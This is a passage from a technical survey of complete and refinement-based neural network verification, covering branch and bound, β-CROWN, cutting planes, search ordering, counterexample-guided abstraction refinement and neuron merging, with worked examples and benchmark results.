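1. Put the whole problem on a list of open cases.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, close the case.
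3. Otherwise, run the real network on a candidate input from the case. If its margin is zero or less, return it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the list is empty, return "holds".

The scheme does not specify which case to take next, how to split it or how to compute the bound. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is one instance of the scheme, with its repairs replacing step 3.

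For a ReLU network, the algorithm always stops if each split fixes one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other. The two parts together contain every input of the original case. No case needs a second split on the same ReLU, so if the network has n ReLUs, a chain of splits has at most n steps. The tree then has at most 2^n leaves and 2^(n+1) − 1 cases in total.

Once a case has fixed all n ReLUs, it covers a single activation pattern, so linear programming either finds the exact minimum margin or shows that the pattern's region is empty. If the region is empty or the minimum is positive, the case contains no counterexample. Otherwise, the input at the minimum is a counterexample, because the real network gives it the same margin. This holds even if a ReLU's input is exactly zero there, since its active and inactive formulas agree at zero. The algorithm therefore ends with a correct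 verdict, at least in exact arithmetic.

The proof does not extend to sigmoids, which are still curved after a split. Verifiers can split them, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN does so with a method called GenBaB. But the proof doesn't guarantee that verifiers will finish when they split sigmoids.

### The search tree of the small network

With c = 2.5, the small network needs two splits. The bounds come from DeepPoly or CROWN, with the exact formula replacing the upper line for any neuron that the case fixes.

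| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value in the box | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | Split on h1 |
| h1 inactive | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 | Close |
| h1 active | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 | Split on h2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | Close |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | Close |

In the third row, the bound is lowest at (1, 1), where the real margin is 0.5, so the candidate is spurious and the search continues.

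The tree has three end points, while the network has four activation patterns. However, the verifier computed five bounds, so checking the four patterns would have been quicker on a network this small. The method saves work on larger networks. In an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs, closing a case after 20 splits rules out 2^280 activation patterns at once.

If the verifier runs out of time, the lowest bound among the leaves of the tree is still a valid lower bound on the margin. A complete verifier that stops early therefore gives the same kind of result as an incomplete one, with a tighter bound than it had before splitting.

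### Splitting the box or splitting neurons

A verifier can also split the input box. Halving the small network's box along x1 gives a bound of about 1.17 for the half with x1 ≤ 0 and −0.17 for the other. Halving that second box along x1 again gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so three boxes prove the property. Halving along x2 first would be a poor choice because both halves would have a bound of −0.17.

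ReluVal, the verifier from the paper with the steering example, splits the input box this way, using gradients to choose which input's range to halve. A smaller box narrows the ranges of neuron values in every layer. It also always contains some inputs, whereas a combination of neuron splits may rule out every input.

Splitting inputs becomes impractical when there are many of them. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image once gives more than 10^924.

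Bunel and colleagues compared both kinds of splitting. Their best input-splitting method settled 185 of 188 questions about the five-input ACAS Xu networks within an hour, while Reluplex settled 149 within two hours. Reluplex used a different and possibly slower linear programming solver, which accounts for some of the difference. Splitting inputs rather than neurons explains little of the difference, because a simple neuron-splitting method with the same tight bounds did almost as well as simple input splitting. The larger gains came from carefully choosing which input to split and recomputing the bounds after every split.

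On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, the same input-splitting method did much worse than a mixed-integer solver, and a neuron-splitting method called BaBSR did best. Recomputing every bound with linear programs worked badly on these networks, and a neuron-splitting method that did so solved none of the easy questions within 100 seconds.

Splitting the input box usually works better when a network has few inputs, and splitting neurons usually works better when it has many. One exception is a set of artificial networks with highly correlated neurons, on which input splitting did worst even though the networks had at most 25 inputs.

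Input splitting also has a weaker guarantee. Suppose the margin touches zero at a single point. Every box around that point, however small, has a lower bound of zero or less, so the verifier never stops unless it tests that exact point. Charon, a verifier Greg Anderson and colleagues presented in 2019, avoids this by accepting any input whose margin is at most a small number δ as a counterexample. Its proofs are still valid, but a "counterexample" may be an input that the network classifies correctly by δ or less.

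### Split constraints in bound propagation

When CROWN bounds a case, it can use the exact formula for a neuron that the case has fixed, but it still minimizes over the whole box, including inputs outside the case. This caused no problems in the search tree above, but it can make the verifier fail.

For example, the margin h1 + h2 − x1 + 0.5 has a true minimum of 0.5, but CROWN's first bound is −0.5. If both neurons are active, the margin is x1 + 0.5, and its lower bound is again −0.5, reached at x1 = −1. But both neurons are active only if x1 ≥ |x2|, so that point is outside this case. The other three patterns also give −0.5 for the same reason, so the verifier has split every neuron and still hasn't proved that the margin is positive.

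CROWN with neuron splitting is not complete by itself. Xu and colleagues ran bound propagation on GPUs for speed but still needed a linear programming solver to guarantee an answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for the solver by giving each split a multiplier β. If the neuron is active, its input z is at least 0, so subtracting β·z from a lower bound, with β ≥ 0, leaves a valid lower bound for every input in the case. If the neuron is inactive, the method adds β·z instead. In the example with both neurons active, the bound becomes

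x1 + 0.5 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

With both multipliers at 0, this is CROWN's bound, and its minimum over the box is −0.5. With both at 0.1, the formula is 0.8·x1 + 0.5, and the minimum rises to −0.3. With both at 0.5, the x1 terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, which is exact.

In a deeper network, β-CROWN adds each multiplier's term when the backward pass reaches the neuron's layer, then continues substituting towards the input. It tunes the multipliers and the slopes α together, in the same way that α-CROWN tunes the slopes. If the limits on the neurons' inputs stay fixed, the best α and β give exactly the bound of the linear program with the split constraints.

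The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible cases. Suppose one split requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and another requires x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0. Giving both constraints the same multiplier β adds β·(x1 + x2) − β·(x1 + x2 − 1) = β to the bound. The bound grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier can rule out the case.

This method suits GPUs because every case goes through the same matrix multiplications and differs only in its fixed neurons, multipliers and slopes, so the GPU can process many cases in one batch. The table shows averages for 100 robustness questions about a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per question. BaBSR and FSB are two rules for choosing which neuron to split.

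| Method | Seconds | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Xu and colleagues | 695 | about 120,000 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | about 510,000 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | about 208,000 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches as the linear programming method in a tenth of the time. Computing bounds quickly therefore mattered more here than having fewer branches. The figures for the first two methods come from their own papers, so the hardware differs.

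The last row also supports the claim that case splitting is slow only on hard questions. If each of the three timeouts counts as a full hour, they account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average, and the other 97 questions took about 10 seconds each on average. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN solved over 90% of the questions within 10 seconds.

### Choosing the neuron

BaBSR, from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. For a neuron that uses its upper line, the score without the bias terms is

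w·(−ul)/(u − l),

where l and u are the limits on the neuron's input and w is the size of its weight in the margin. This is the height of the relaxation's triangle times the weight. Both neurons in the small network score 1, so it doesn't matter which comes first. For two neurons of weight 1 whose inputs range from −2 to 18 and from −4 to 4, the scores are 1.8 and 2, so BaBSR splits the one with the narrower range.

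A single backward pass scores all the neurons. The scores are rough estimates because they assume that a split changes nothing else. When neurons are highly correlated, fixing one also narrows the ranges of the others, and BaBSR was among the weakest neuron-splitting methods on such a network. The scores can also become unreliable after many splits. Bunel and colleagues suspect this is why BaBSR fell slightly behind a mixed-integer solver on the hardest questions about a small digit classifier, though it easily beat the solver on the simpler ones.

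FSB, or filtered smart branching, uses BaBSR to pick a few promising neurons, bounds the cases that splitting each one would create, and chooses the neuron with the best result. This takes more work per split, but it cut the branches by about 60% and the average time by almost half in the table above. On a deeper network, the branches fell from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split.

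### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

A closed case can also help with the rest of the search. Recall that the mixed-integer encoding gives each unstable neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the verifier has closed the case where both neurons of the small network are active. Any counterexample must then satisfy

a1 + a2 ≤ 1.

An extra inequality of this kind, called a cutting plane or cut, excludes points that the relaxation allows but that cannot lead to a counterexample. Without the cut, the relaxation's lowest margin is −0.5, for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. The encoding's inequalities force a1 and a2 to be 0.75 there, so the cut excludes this point. Since the encoding also requires h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h2 ≤ 2·a2, the cut gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2. This raises the lowest margin to 0.5, which proves the property for all the remaining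 patterns at once.

GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and includes them in bound propagation. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cuts from cases the search has already closed. It can handle benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares the three methods on the same hardware. On one digit classifier, β-CROWN proved 71% of the images robust, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76%; no verifier could have proved more than 76.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 42%, 47.5% and 48%, and the average time rose from 4 seconds with β-CROWN to about 10 with GCP-CROWN and 9 with BICCOS. Cuts helped much less on a larger CIFAR-100 benchmark, where BICCOS proved 121 properties and β-CROWN 119.

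NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses closed cases to guide its search. It follows DPLL(T), the standard design for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic, and treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. Suppose it closes a case with neuron 3 active, neuron 7 inactive and neuron 12 active, and finds that the states of neurons 3 and 12 alone were enough to close it. It then records a rule that at least one of those two neurons must be inactive. Whenever it later sets neuron 3 to active, it can set neuron 12 to inactive without a split. Reluplex used a simpler form of the same idea when it traced contradictions to their cause.

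A learned rule and a cut can express the same constraint. For example, a1 + a2 ≤ 1 means that at least one of the two neurons is inactive. Unlike the rule, the cut also tightens the bounds when neither neuron has been fixed.

There is some evidence that NeuralSAT does well without powerful hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 690 problems on an eight-core machine and did not mention a GPU. It solved 47 problems that α,β-CROWN did not, and missed 11 that α,β-CROWN solved. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflict learning, though, because NeuralSAT first ran a random attack to find the easy violations.

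### Shrinking the box

Verifiers usually compute the limits on hidden neurons once, at the start, and reuse them for every case. Recomputing them after each split would tighten the relaxation, but Zhou and colleagues say this can take 10 seconds per case on a network with around a thousand unstable neurons. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, uses formulas the verifier has already computed to rule out part of the box.

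In the small network, the first bound is 0.5 − x1. An ordinary verifier keeps only its minimum, −0.5. But the formula also proves that the margin is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so only inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5, a quarter of the box, still need checking. On those inputs, each ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2, and the new bound is 0.1, which proves the property without any split.

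Clip-and-Verify does this in two ways. Relaxed clipping replaces the box with the smallest box that contains all the inputs still in question, then updates the neurons' limits from stored formulas, which takes about 0.3 seconds instead of 10. A constraint such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 doesn't shrink the box, because it cuts the box diagonally and the smallest box around the remaining half is the original one. Complete clipping applies the constraint itself while bounding each selected neuron. For a neuron with input x1 + 2·x2, the same constraint raises the lower limit from −3 to −1. Complete clipping searches over only one multiplier at a time, and on a GPU it was about 880 times as fast as a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations.

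The table shows the effect on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. Case counts are in millions and times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 | 5.3 | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 | 1.5 | 281 | 150 | 169 |
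| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on the first benchmark but reduced the running time by only about 27%. On the third, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of speed, and relaxed clipping is the safer default. Across these benchmarks, clipping solved only one additional property, on ACAS Xu.

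Clipping made more difference on harder problems. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, adding complete clipping to BICCOS raised the number of proved properties from 121 to 131. For two drone controllers, α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out after three days. Complete clipping finished the smaller problem in about 22 hours and the larger in 29, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours on the smaller and timed out on the larger.

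### The order of the cases

To prove a property, the verifier must close every case, so their order makes little difference. If the property is false, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so a good order can save a lot of time.

Oliva, the verifier of Zhang and colleagues, takes the most suspicious case first. For a case with a negative bound p and a spurious candidate, the suspiciousness is

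0.5·(depth/K) + 0.5·(p/p_min),

where depth is the number of splits that led to the case, K is the number of ReLUs and p_min is the bound that serves as the scale. A deeper case has fewer relaxed neurons, so a negative bound there is more likely to reflect a real violation. A second version of Oliva sometimes picks the less suspicious branch at random, and does so less and less often as the search goes on. This helps it escape from a branch that only looked promising.

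On the 690 problems, the median speed-up over a first-come, first-served search with the same bounds was about 2.2 times, the mean about 7 and the maximum 81. The gains came from false properties, while the time for true ones stayed about the same. They also came mostly from the CIFAR-10 networks, since the median speed-up on the two digit classifiers was only 1.04 to 1.17. One problem took about 50 times as long.

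Oliva also solved many more of the CIFAR-10 problems than α,β-CROWN, for example 154 against 58 on one network, but this comparison is unfair to α,β-CROWN, which relies on processing large batches on a GPU. The comparison with Oliva's own baseline is much better evidence that the order helps.

### Properties that compare several runs

To verify global robustness, a verifier has to analyze two runs of the network at once. SABRE, the 2026 method of Fukuda and colleagues, splits on the difference between the inputs that the same ReLU receives in the two runs, rather than splitting the neurons of each run separately. One case covers positive differences and the other covers negative ones. On 817 problems, including some about ACAS Xu and CIFAR-10, SABRE solved more and took less time than methods that split individual neurons.

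SABRE gives up completeness in exchange. If a ReLU's input is 1 higher in the first run than in the second, its output may be anywhere from 0 to 1 higher, depending on where the two inputs lie relative to zero. Knowing the sign of the difference narrows the range but doesn't make the relationship linear, so SABRE can still return a false alarm after splitting every difference.

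## The case for refining the abstraction from its false alarms

Branch and bound has to choose which neuron to split next. Standard rules such as BaBSR choose by the range of each neuron's input and the neuron's weight in the margin, and they ignore any spurious counterexample the verifier has just found. Supporters of counterexample-guided refinement consider this a waste. At a spurious counterexample, the verifier can compare each neuron's value in the abstraction with its real output, find the errors that caused the false alarm, and correct those first.

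In the small network with c = 2.5, the first neuron's upper line causes all of the error at the spurious counterexample (1, −1), so bounding the second neuron more precisely would not remove this false alarm.

The approach could save a lot of work on large networks, because a property may depend on only some of a network's details. A verifier that starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail only in response to false alarms may prove the property while most of the abstraction is still coarse.

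### The refinement loop

The general method is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for model checking, which verifies models of hardware and software. For a neural network it works as follows:

1. Build an abstraction of the network.
2. Try to prove the property on the abstraction. If this succeeds, return "holds".
3. Otherwise, take a counterexample from the abstraction and run the real network on it. If it violates the property there too, return "violated".
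4. Otherwise, make the abstraction more precise, so that it excludes this counterexample, and go back to step 2.

The refined abstraction must still include every behavior of the real network, or a later verdict that the property holds could be wrong. The refinement loop is guaranteed to end only if a finite number of refinements turns the abstraction back into the real network.

Gokavarapu's design is a simple version of the loop. It treats a set of neurons exactly and relaxes all the others. The set starts empty, and each spurious counterexample adds the neurons whose values did not match a real ReLU. In the small network, the counterexample (1, −1) adds the first neuron. The lowest abstract margin is still −0.5, but it now occurs at (1, 1), where the second neuron's upper line is 1 too high. Adding the second neuron makes the analysis of the whole network exact and gives the true minimum,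 0.5.

Gokavarapu proves that refinement excludes the counterexample that prompted it. This guarantee is weak because, as the example shows, another false alarm can appear elsewhere with the same abstract margin.

### The first use on a neural network

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) applied the idea to a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand. The network's six inputs are the joint angles, and its one output is the hand's position along one axis, in metres. The property to be verified is that the output stays within fixed limits for all allowed joint angles.

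The hidden neurons are sigmoids, and the abstraction covers each sigmoid's curve with a row of boxes of width p. Because the slope is at most 1/4, the curve rises by at most p/4 across each box, so boxes of height p/4 are tall enough to contain it. After a spurious counterexample, the program divides p by a fixed number and starts again.

Pulina and Tacchella's refinement makes every box of every neuron smaller, regardless of where the false alarm occurred. They acknowledge that it is "not guided by the counterexample, but just caused by it", and call it counterexample-triggered instead of counterexample-guided. The table shows how many rounds their program needed for different limits.

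| Limits on the output | Verdict | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 to 0.35 | Violated | 8 | 1.95 |
| −0.45 to 0.45 | Violated | 9 | 3.15 |
| −0.55 to 0.55 | Violated | 12 | 6.87 |
| −0.575 to 0.575 | Holds | 11 | 6.16 |
| −0.6 to 0.6 | Holds | 1 | 0.79 |
| −0.65 to 0.65 | Holds | 1 | 0.80 |

All the positions in the training data were between −0.35 and 0.35, but the network can predict positions more than 0.55 from zero. As with branch and bound, the hardest properties to decide are those that only just hold or only just fail.

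Smooth curves make it hard to decide how much to refine. No finite number of boxes reproduces a sigmoid exactly, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* warns that refining S-shaped functions too aggressively can create more cases than current verifiers can handle. It proposes a counterexample-guided strategy for refining these functions.

Pulina and Tacchella found a second use for false alarms. A spurious counterexample is an input on which a slightly less precise network would break the limits, so it may also be a weak spot of the real network. Adding these inputs to the training data produced safer networks. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* doubts that this would be practical for networks that take a long time to train. The robot-arm network had only three hidden neurons and 141 training examples,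 and it trained in less than a second. The post also points out that a developer who only needs the output to stay in a range can clip any value outside it.

### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build the abstraction by merging neurons of the original network until few are left. The smaller network is still an ordinary ReLU network, so any verifier for ReLU networks can check it.

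The method needs a network with one output that must stay below a limit. In the small network, this output is the rival's score, h1 + h2, and the limit is c. The merged network must never give a lower output than the original, so if the merged network's output stays below the limit, the original's does too.

To guarantee this, the method must determine whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. Some neurons do both, because they affect the output through several later neurons. The method splits each of these into copies that keep the same inputs and divide the outgoing connections among them. It first separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones. It then works backwards from the output, separating connections to neurons that raise the output from connections to neurons that lower it. Each neuron needs at most four copies, and the enlarged network computes the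 same function as the original.

Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they belong to the same one of the four classes. For neurons that raise the output, the rules are:

- The merged neuron's weight from each input is the larger of the two original weights.
- Its outgoing weight to each later neuron is the sum of the two original weights.

With these incoming weights, the merged neuron's value is at least as high as that of either original neuron. Its outgoing connections then have at least the combined effect of the originals, so the output stays the same or rises. For neurons that lower the output, the method takes the smaller incoming weight instead.

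The rule for incoming weights is valid only if the inputs are never negative. This is always true in later layers, whose inputs come from ReLUs, but the small network's inputs range from −1 to 1. Merging its neurons directly would give 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is 0 at (1, −1), although the real sum there is 2.

Shifting both inputs by 1 solves this. Let x1' = x1 + 1 and x2' = x2 + 1, so that both range from 0 to 2. The neurons become

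h1 = ReLU(x1' + x2' − 2)

h2 = ReLU(x1' − x2').

Both raise the output through positive weights, so they can merge. The larger incoming weight is 1 for each input, and the outgoing weights add up to 2. Elboher and colleagues leave out the constants, but a later version of the method takes the larger one, which is 0 here. The merged network's output is therefore

2·ReLU(x1' + x2').

The abstraction's highest output is 8, at x1' = x2' = 2, which is the point (1, 1) in the original coordinates. With c = 2.5, the abstract margin there is −5.5. The real network outputs 2 + 0 = 2 at the same point, which gives a margin of 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious.

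The bound of 8 is twice the 4 that plain interval analysis gives. Merging h1 and h2 loses this much precision because h1 rises with x2 and h2 falls with it, while the merged neuron rises with both inputs. The loss is much smaller when neurons have similar weights.

### Undoing merges

Refinement takes one neuron out of a merged group. To choose the neuron, the tool runs the original and merged networks on the spurious counterexample. For each original neuron and each of its incoming connections, it multiplies the change that merging made to the connection's weight by the difference between the neuron's value and the merged neuron's value. It then takes the neuron with the largest product out of its group.

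Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with three merged neurons whose weights from the first input are 1, 4 and 2. The merged neuron gets the largest weight, 4. At a spurious counterexample where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the original neurons output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron outputs 4. Each neuron's largest product is 3 × 3 = 9 for the first, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so refinement removes the first neuron from the group.

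One refinement step may not exclude the counterexample. But each step undoes a merge, so after finitely many steps the tool returns to the original network. The method is therefore complete if the verifier that checks the networks is complete.

The tool can start by merging neurons until each hidden layer has at most four, or it can stop as soon as one of a set of sample inputs violates the property in the merged network. In tests by Elboher and colleagues, merging as much as possible was almost always faster, although they had expected stopping early to work better. The tiny networks caused more false alarms, but the verifier could check each network quickly.

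Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, using Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 20 hours per question. On 90 questions about two properties, Marabou solved 35 by itself and 58 with merging. On the questions both versions solved, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The networks that settled the questions were larger than the originals, with 385 neurons on average compared with 310. The researchers suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

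The results for local robustness were mixed. On questions that Marabou solved both with and without merging, merging reduced the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026, and the final networks had an average of only 104 neurons. This is the best evidence that a proof can ignore much of a network's detail. However, Marabou solved 893 of the 900 questions without merging and only 805 with it. The questions were also fairly easy, because Elboher and colleagues chose inputs for which the network's top-ranked advisory was well ahead of the next best.

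*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) extends abstraction and refinement to convolutional networks with a framework called CNN-ABS.

### Freezing neurons

The preprocessing step can make a network four times as large before any merging. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to a factor of two by using only two classes, neurons that raise the output and neurons that lower it. Its tool, NARv, can also simplify the network by freezing a neuron, which means replacing it with a constant. The constant is the upper limit on the neuron's value if the neuron raises the output, and the lower limit if it lowers the output.

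Freezing works better than merging in the small network. The second neuron's upper limit is 2, so freezing it gives ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2, which is at most 4, compared with 8 after merging. That bound is still above c = 2.5, so NARv would have to restore the neuron to prove the property. Before each step, NARv estimates how much precision merging and freezing would lose and chooses the one that loses less.

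The order in which NARv undoes these steps matters. Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D, all four raise the output, and the weights are 3 from A to C, 1 from A to D, 2 from B to C and 4 from B to D. Merging C and D first leaves weights of 3 from A and 4 from B, and merging A and B then gives a weight of 7. Merging A and B first gives weights of 5 to C and 5 to D, and merging C and D then gives a weight of only 5. Liu and colleagues show that undoing steps in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. NARv therefore records the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

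One experiment compared NARv with CEGAR-NN, the tool of Elboher and colleagues, on 900 robustness questions about the ACAS Xu networks for each of four values of ε. Both tools used Marabou, with a limit of one hour per question. At ε = 0.01, NARv solved 888 questions and the better version of CEGAR-NN solved 892. At ε = 0.04, NARv solved 886 and CEGAR-NN solved 327.

When CEGAR-NN succeeded at ε = 0.04, its final networks averaged 884 hidden neurons, almost three times the original 300. NARv's averaged 229. CEGAR-NN's result is hard to reconcile with the average of 104 in the earlier robustness test. The two studies used different questions and time limits, but the conflict weakens the evidence that most of a network's detail is unnecessary.

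The next table shows how many robustness questions Marabou and Planet, another complete verifier, solved for larger networks with and without NARv. Each question had a 10-hour time limit. The digit classifier has 512 hidden neurons and the CIFAR-10 network has 600.

| Network | Questions | Marabou | Marabou with NARv | Planet | Planet with NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε from 0.02 to 0.05 | 100 | 69 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
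| CIFAR-10, ε from 0.001 to 0.004 | 48 | 16 | 34 | 1 | 21 |

Planet solved the digit questions without NARv, but adding NARv reduced its average time by 54% to 78%. NARv can, however, slow a verifier down on easy questions. On the digit classifier at ε = 0.02, Marabou averaged 60 seconds alone and 100 seconds with NARv.

These are large gains for two verifiers on small networks. Liu and colleagues did not test NARv with verifiers based on abstract interpretation, so the results do not show whether merging would help a modern GPU verifier, which can handle larger networks without merging.

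### When refinement takes longer than direct verification

In each round of CEGAR, the verifier checks another network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) points out, citing the first CEGAR-NN study, that many rounds can take longer in total than verifying the original network.

In their example, a single input x ranges from 20 to 21. Two neurons compute 10x and x, and the output is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 34x. The output never exceeds 714, so it satisfies the property of staying at or below 800. Merging the neurons changes the output to 7 × 10x = 70x, which is at least 1,400 for every allowed input. The verifier returns a spurious counterexample, and refinement restores the original network, which the verifier must then check as well, so merging has only added work. The same thing happens in the small network,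 where the first refinement undoes the only merge.

Cohen and colleagues try to prevent this by changing the property too. In the example, the merged network's output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original's. Their tool, CEGARETTE-NN, therefore raises the merged network's limit from 800 to 1,486. That network's output never exceeds 1,470, so the first check proves the property.

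On ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, CEGARETTE-NN finished 2,674 questions and CEGAR-NN finished 1,618. On the questions that both finished, CEGARETTE-NN needed fewer refinements in 469 cases and more in 80. The difference in speed was much smaller, with CEGARETTE-NN faster on 764 questions and slower on 677. But on one of the digit classifiers, CEGARETTE-NN finished 529 questions and CEGAR-NN finished 595.

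Merging may contribute little to this improvement. To raise the limit, CEGARETTE-NN first computes an upper bound on the original network's output, and in the example that bound, 714, already proves the property. In general, let u be the upper bound on the original output, l the lower bound on the merged output, and c the original limit, so the raised limit is c + l − u. If u is at most c, the property holds and the merged network is unnecessary. If u is above c, the raised limit is below l, so every input violates it and the check cannot prove anything.

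The results for different kinds of bounds fit this explanation. CEGARETTE-NN finished 397 of the ACAS Xu questions with plain intervals, the same number as CEGAR-NN, and 851 with tighter bounds that track dependencies between neurons.

One possible remedy is to reuse work from earlier rounds instead of starting again each time. Elboher, Cohen and Katz proposed such a method in 2022 for verifiers that split cases.

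### Refining from a region

Other methods keep every neuron and refine the bounds instead. Yang and colleagues do this without using individual counterexamples, which they describe as hard to construct in their setting. Their tool, DeepSRGR, starts with a failed DeepPoly proof, takes the linear constraints that DeepPoly computed, and adds the condition that the margin is zero or less. The region that satisfies all of these constraints contains every false alarm and every real counterexample.

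DeepSRGR then uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest values that each input and each unstable neuron can take in the region. These limits are often narrower than the original ones, so running DeepPoly again gives a better bound. If the region is empty, there is no counterexample.

An earlier example from the same paper had the margin x1 + x2 + 2.5 − ReLU(x1 − x2), for which DeepPoly's lower bound was −0.5. The refinement goes as follows:

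1. The upper line for the ReLU is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, so the abstract margin can be zero or less only where x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3.
2. In that part of the box, x1 is at most 0, x2 is at most −2/3, and the ReLU's input lies between −1/3 and 1 instead of between −2 and 2.
3. With these limits, the upper line becomes 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.25.
4. The lower bound on the margin is now 0.25, so the property holds.

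On the small network with c = 2.5, DeepSRGR reaches the same lower bound of 0.1 as Clip-and-Verify, again without a split, but it needs a linear programming solver.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR on four digit classifiers with 300 to 1,800 hidden neurons, using 50 images for each. DeepPoly proved 72 of the 200 robustness properties and DeepSRGR proved 127. But the refinement was slow, even on a server running up to 96 processes at once. The average time per image ranged from 13 minutes on the smallest network to two and a half hours on the largest, and one image took 17 hours.

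More rounds of refinement helped little. DeepSRGR normally stops after five rounds, and on the smallest network it had failed on 15 images. Allowing 20 rounds proved two of those, and allowing 50 proved no others. In the regions that DeepSRGR could not rule out, no ReLU changed status after the ninth round. The method is incomplete, and unlike branch and bound, it cannot continue once the limits stop improving.

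Narrower limits can make part of the abstraction less precise. For a ReLU with input z between −2 and 3 and output h, DeepPoly uses the lower line h ≥ z, so h must be at least 1 when z is 1. If refinement narrows the range to −2 to 1, DeepPoly switches to h ≥ 0, because this leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. The abstraction then allows h to be 0 when z is 1, which the earlier abstraction excluded.

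Even when refinement fails, the size of the smallest box around the remaining region puts an upper limit on the share of inputs that the network could misclassify. In the small network, the remaining region lies where x1 ≥ 0.5, a quarter of the box, so at least 75% of the inputs are safe. In tests on three ACAS Xu networks, DeepSRGR's limit was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's in more than three quarters of the runs. These proofs ignore rounding errors because the version of DeepPoly written for DeepSRGR does not account for them.

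### Choosing splits from the counterexample

Li and colleagues argue that branch and bound should work as a CEGAR loop. The linear bounds are the abstraction, and splitting a neuron refines it. Their method, DRG-BaB, uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. An input from an ordinary attack could not replace this counterexample, because a failed attack may end at an input that satisfies the property even in the abstraction and so reveals no error in the abstraction.

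DRG stands for directional relaxation gap. For a neuron whose coefficient A in the lower bound is negative, the score is

|A| · (U(z) − ReLU(z)),

where z is the neuron's input at the counterexample and U(z) is the height of its upper line there. If A is positive or zero, the score is 0. DRG-BaB splits the neuron with the highest score.

At (1, −1) in the small network, both coefficients are −1 and the gaps are 1 and 0, so the first neuron scores 1 and the second scores 0. DRG-BaB therefore splits the first neuron, while BaBSR gives both neurons the same score.

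This split removes the false alarm, because the abstract margin at (1, −1) rises from −0.5 to 0.5 whether the first neuron is active or inactive. Splitting the second neuron would have left the margin at −0.5 when that neuron is active. DRG-BaB still needs a second split, because the case with the first neuron active has a new false alarm at (1, 1). The network is symmetric, so starting with the second neuron would also take two splits, and choosing the first saves no splits here.

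The score leaves out neurons with positive coefficients because the lower bound uses their lower lines, whose slopes α-CROWN can tune. The upper line, by contrast, stays fixed unless the neuron's limits change. To test this reasoning, Li and colleagues tried a version that also counted the gaps below the ReLU. On three CIFAR-10 networks, ignoring those gaps reduced the total running time by 70%, 33% and 11%.

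They built DRG-BaB into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and with FSB, which tries several splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time in seconds.

| Network | BaBSR branches | DRG-BaB branches | FSB branches | BaBSR time | DRG-BaB time | FSB time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
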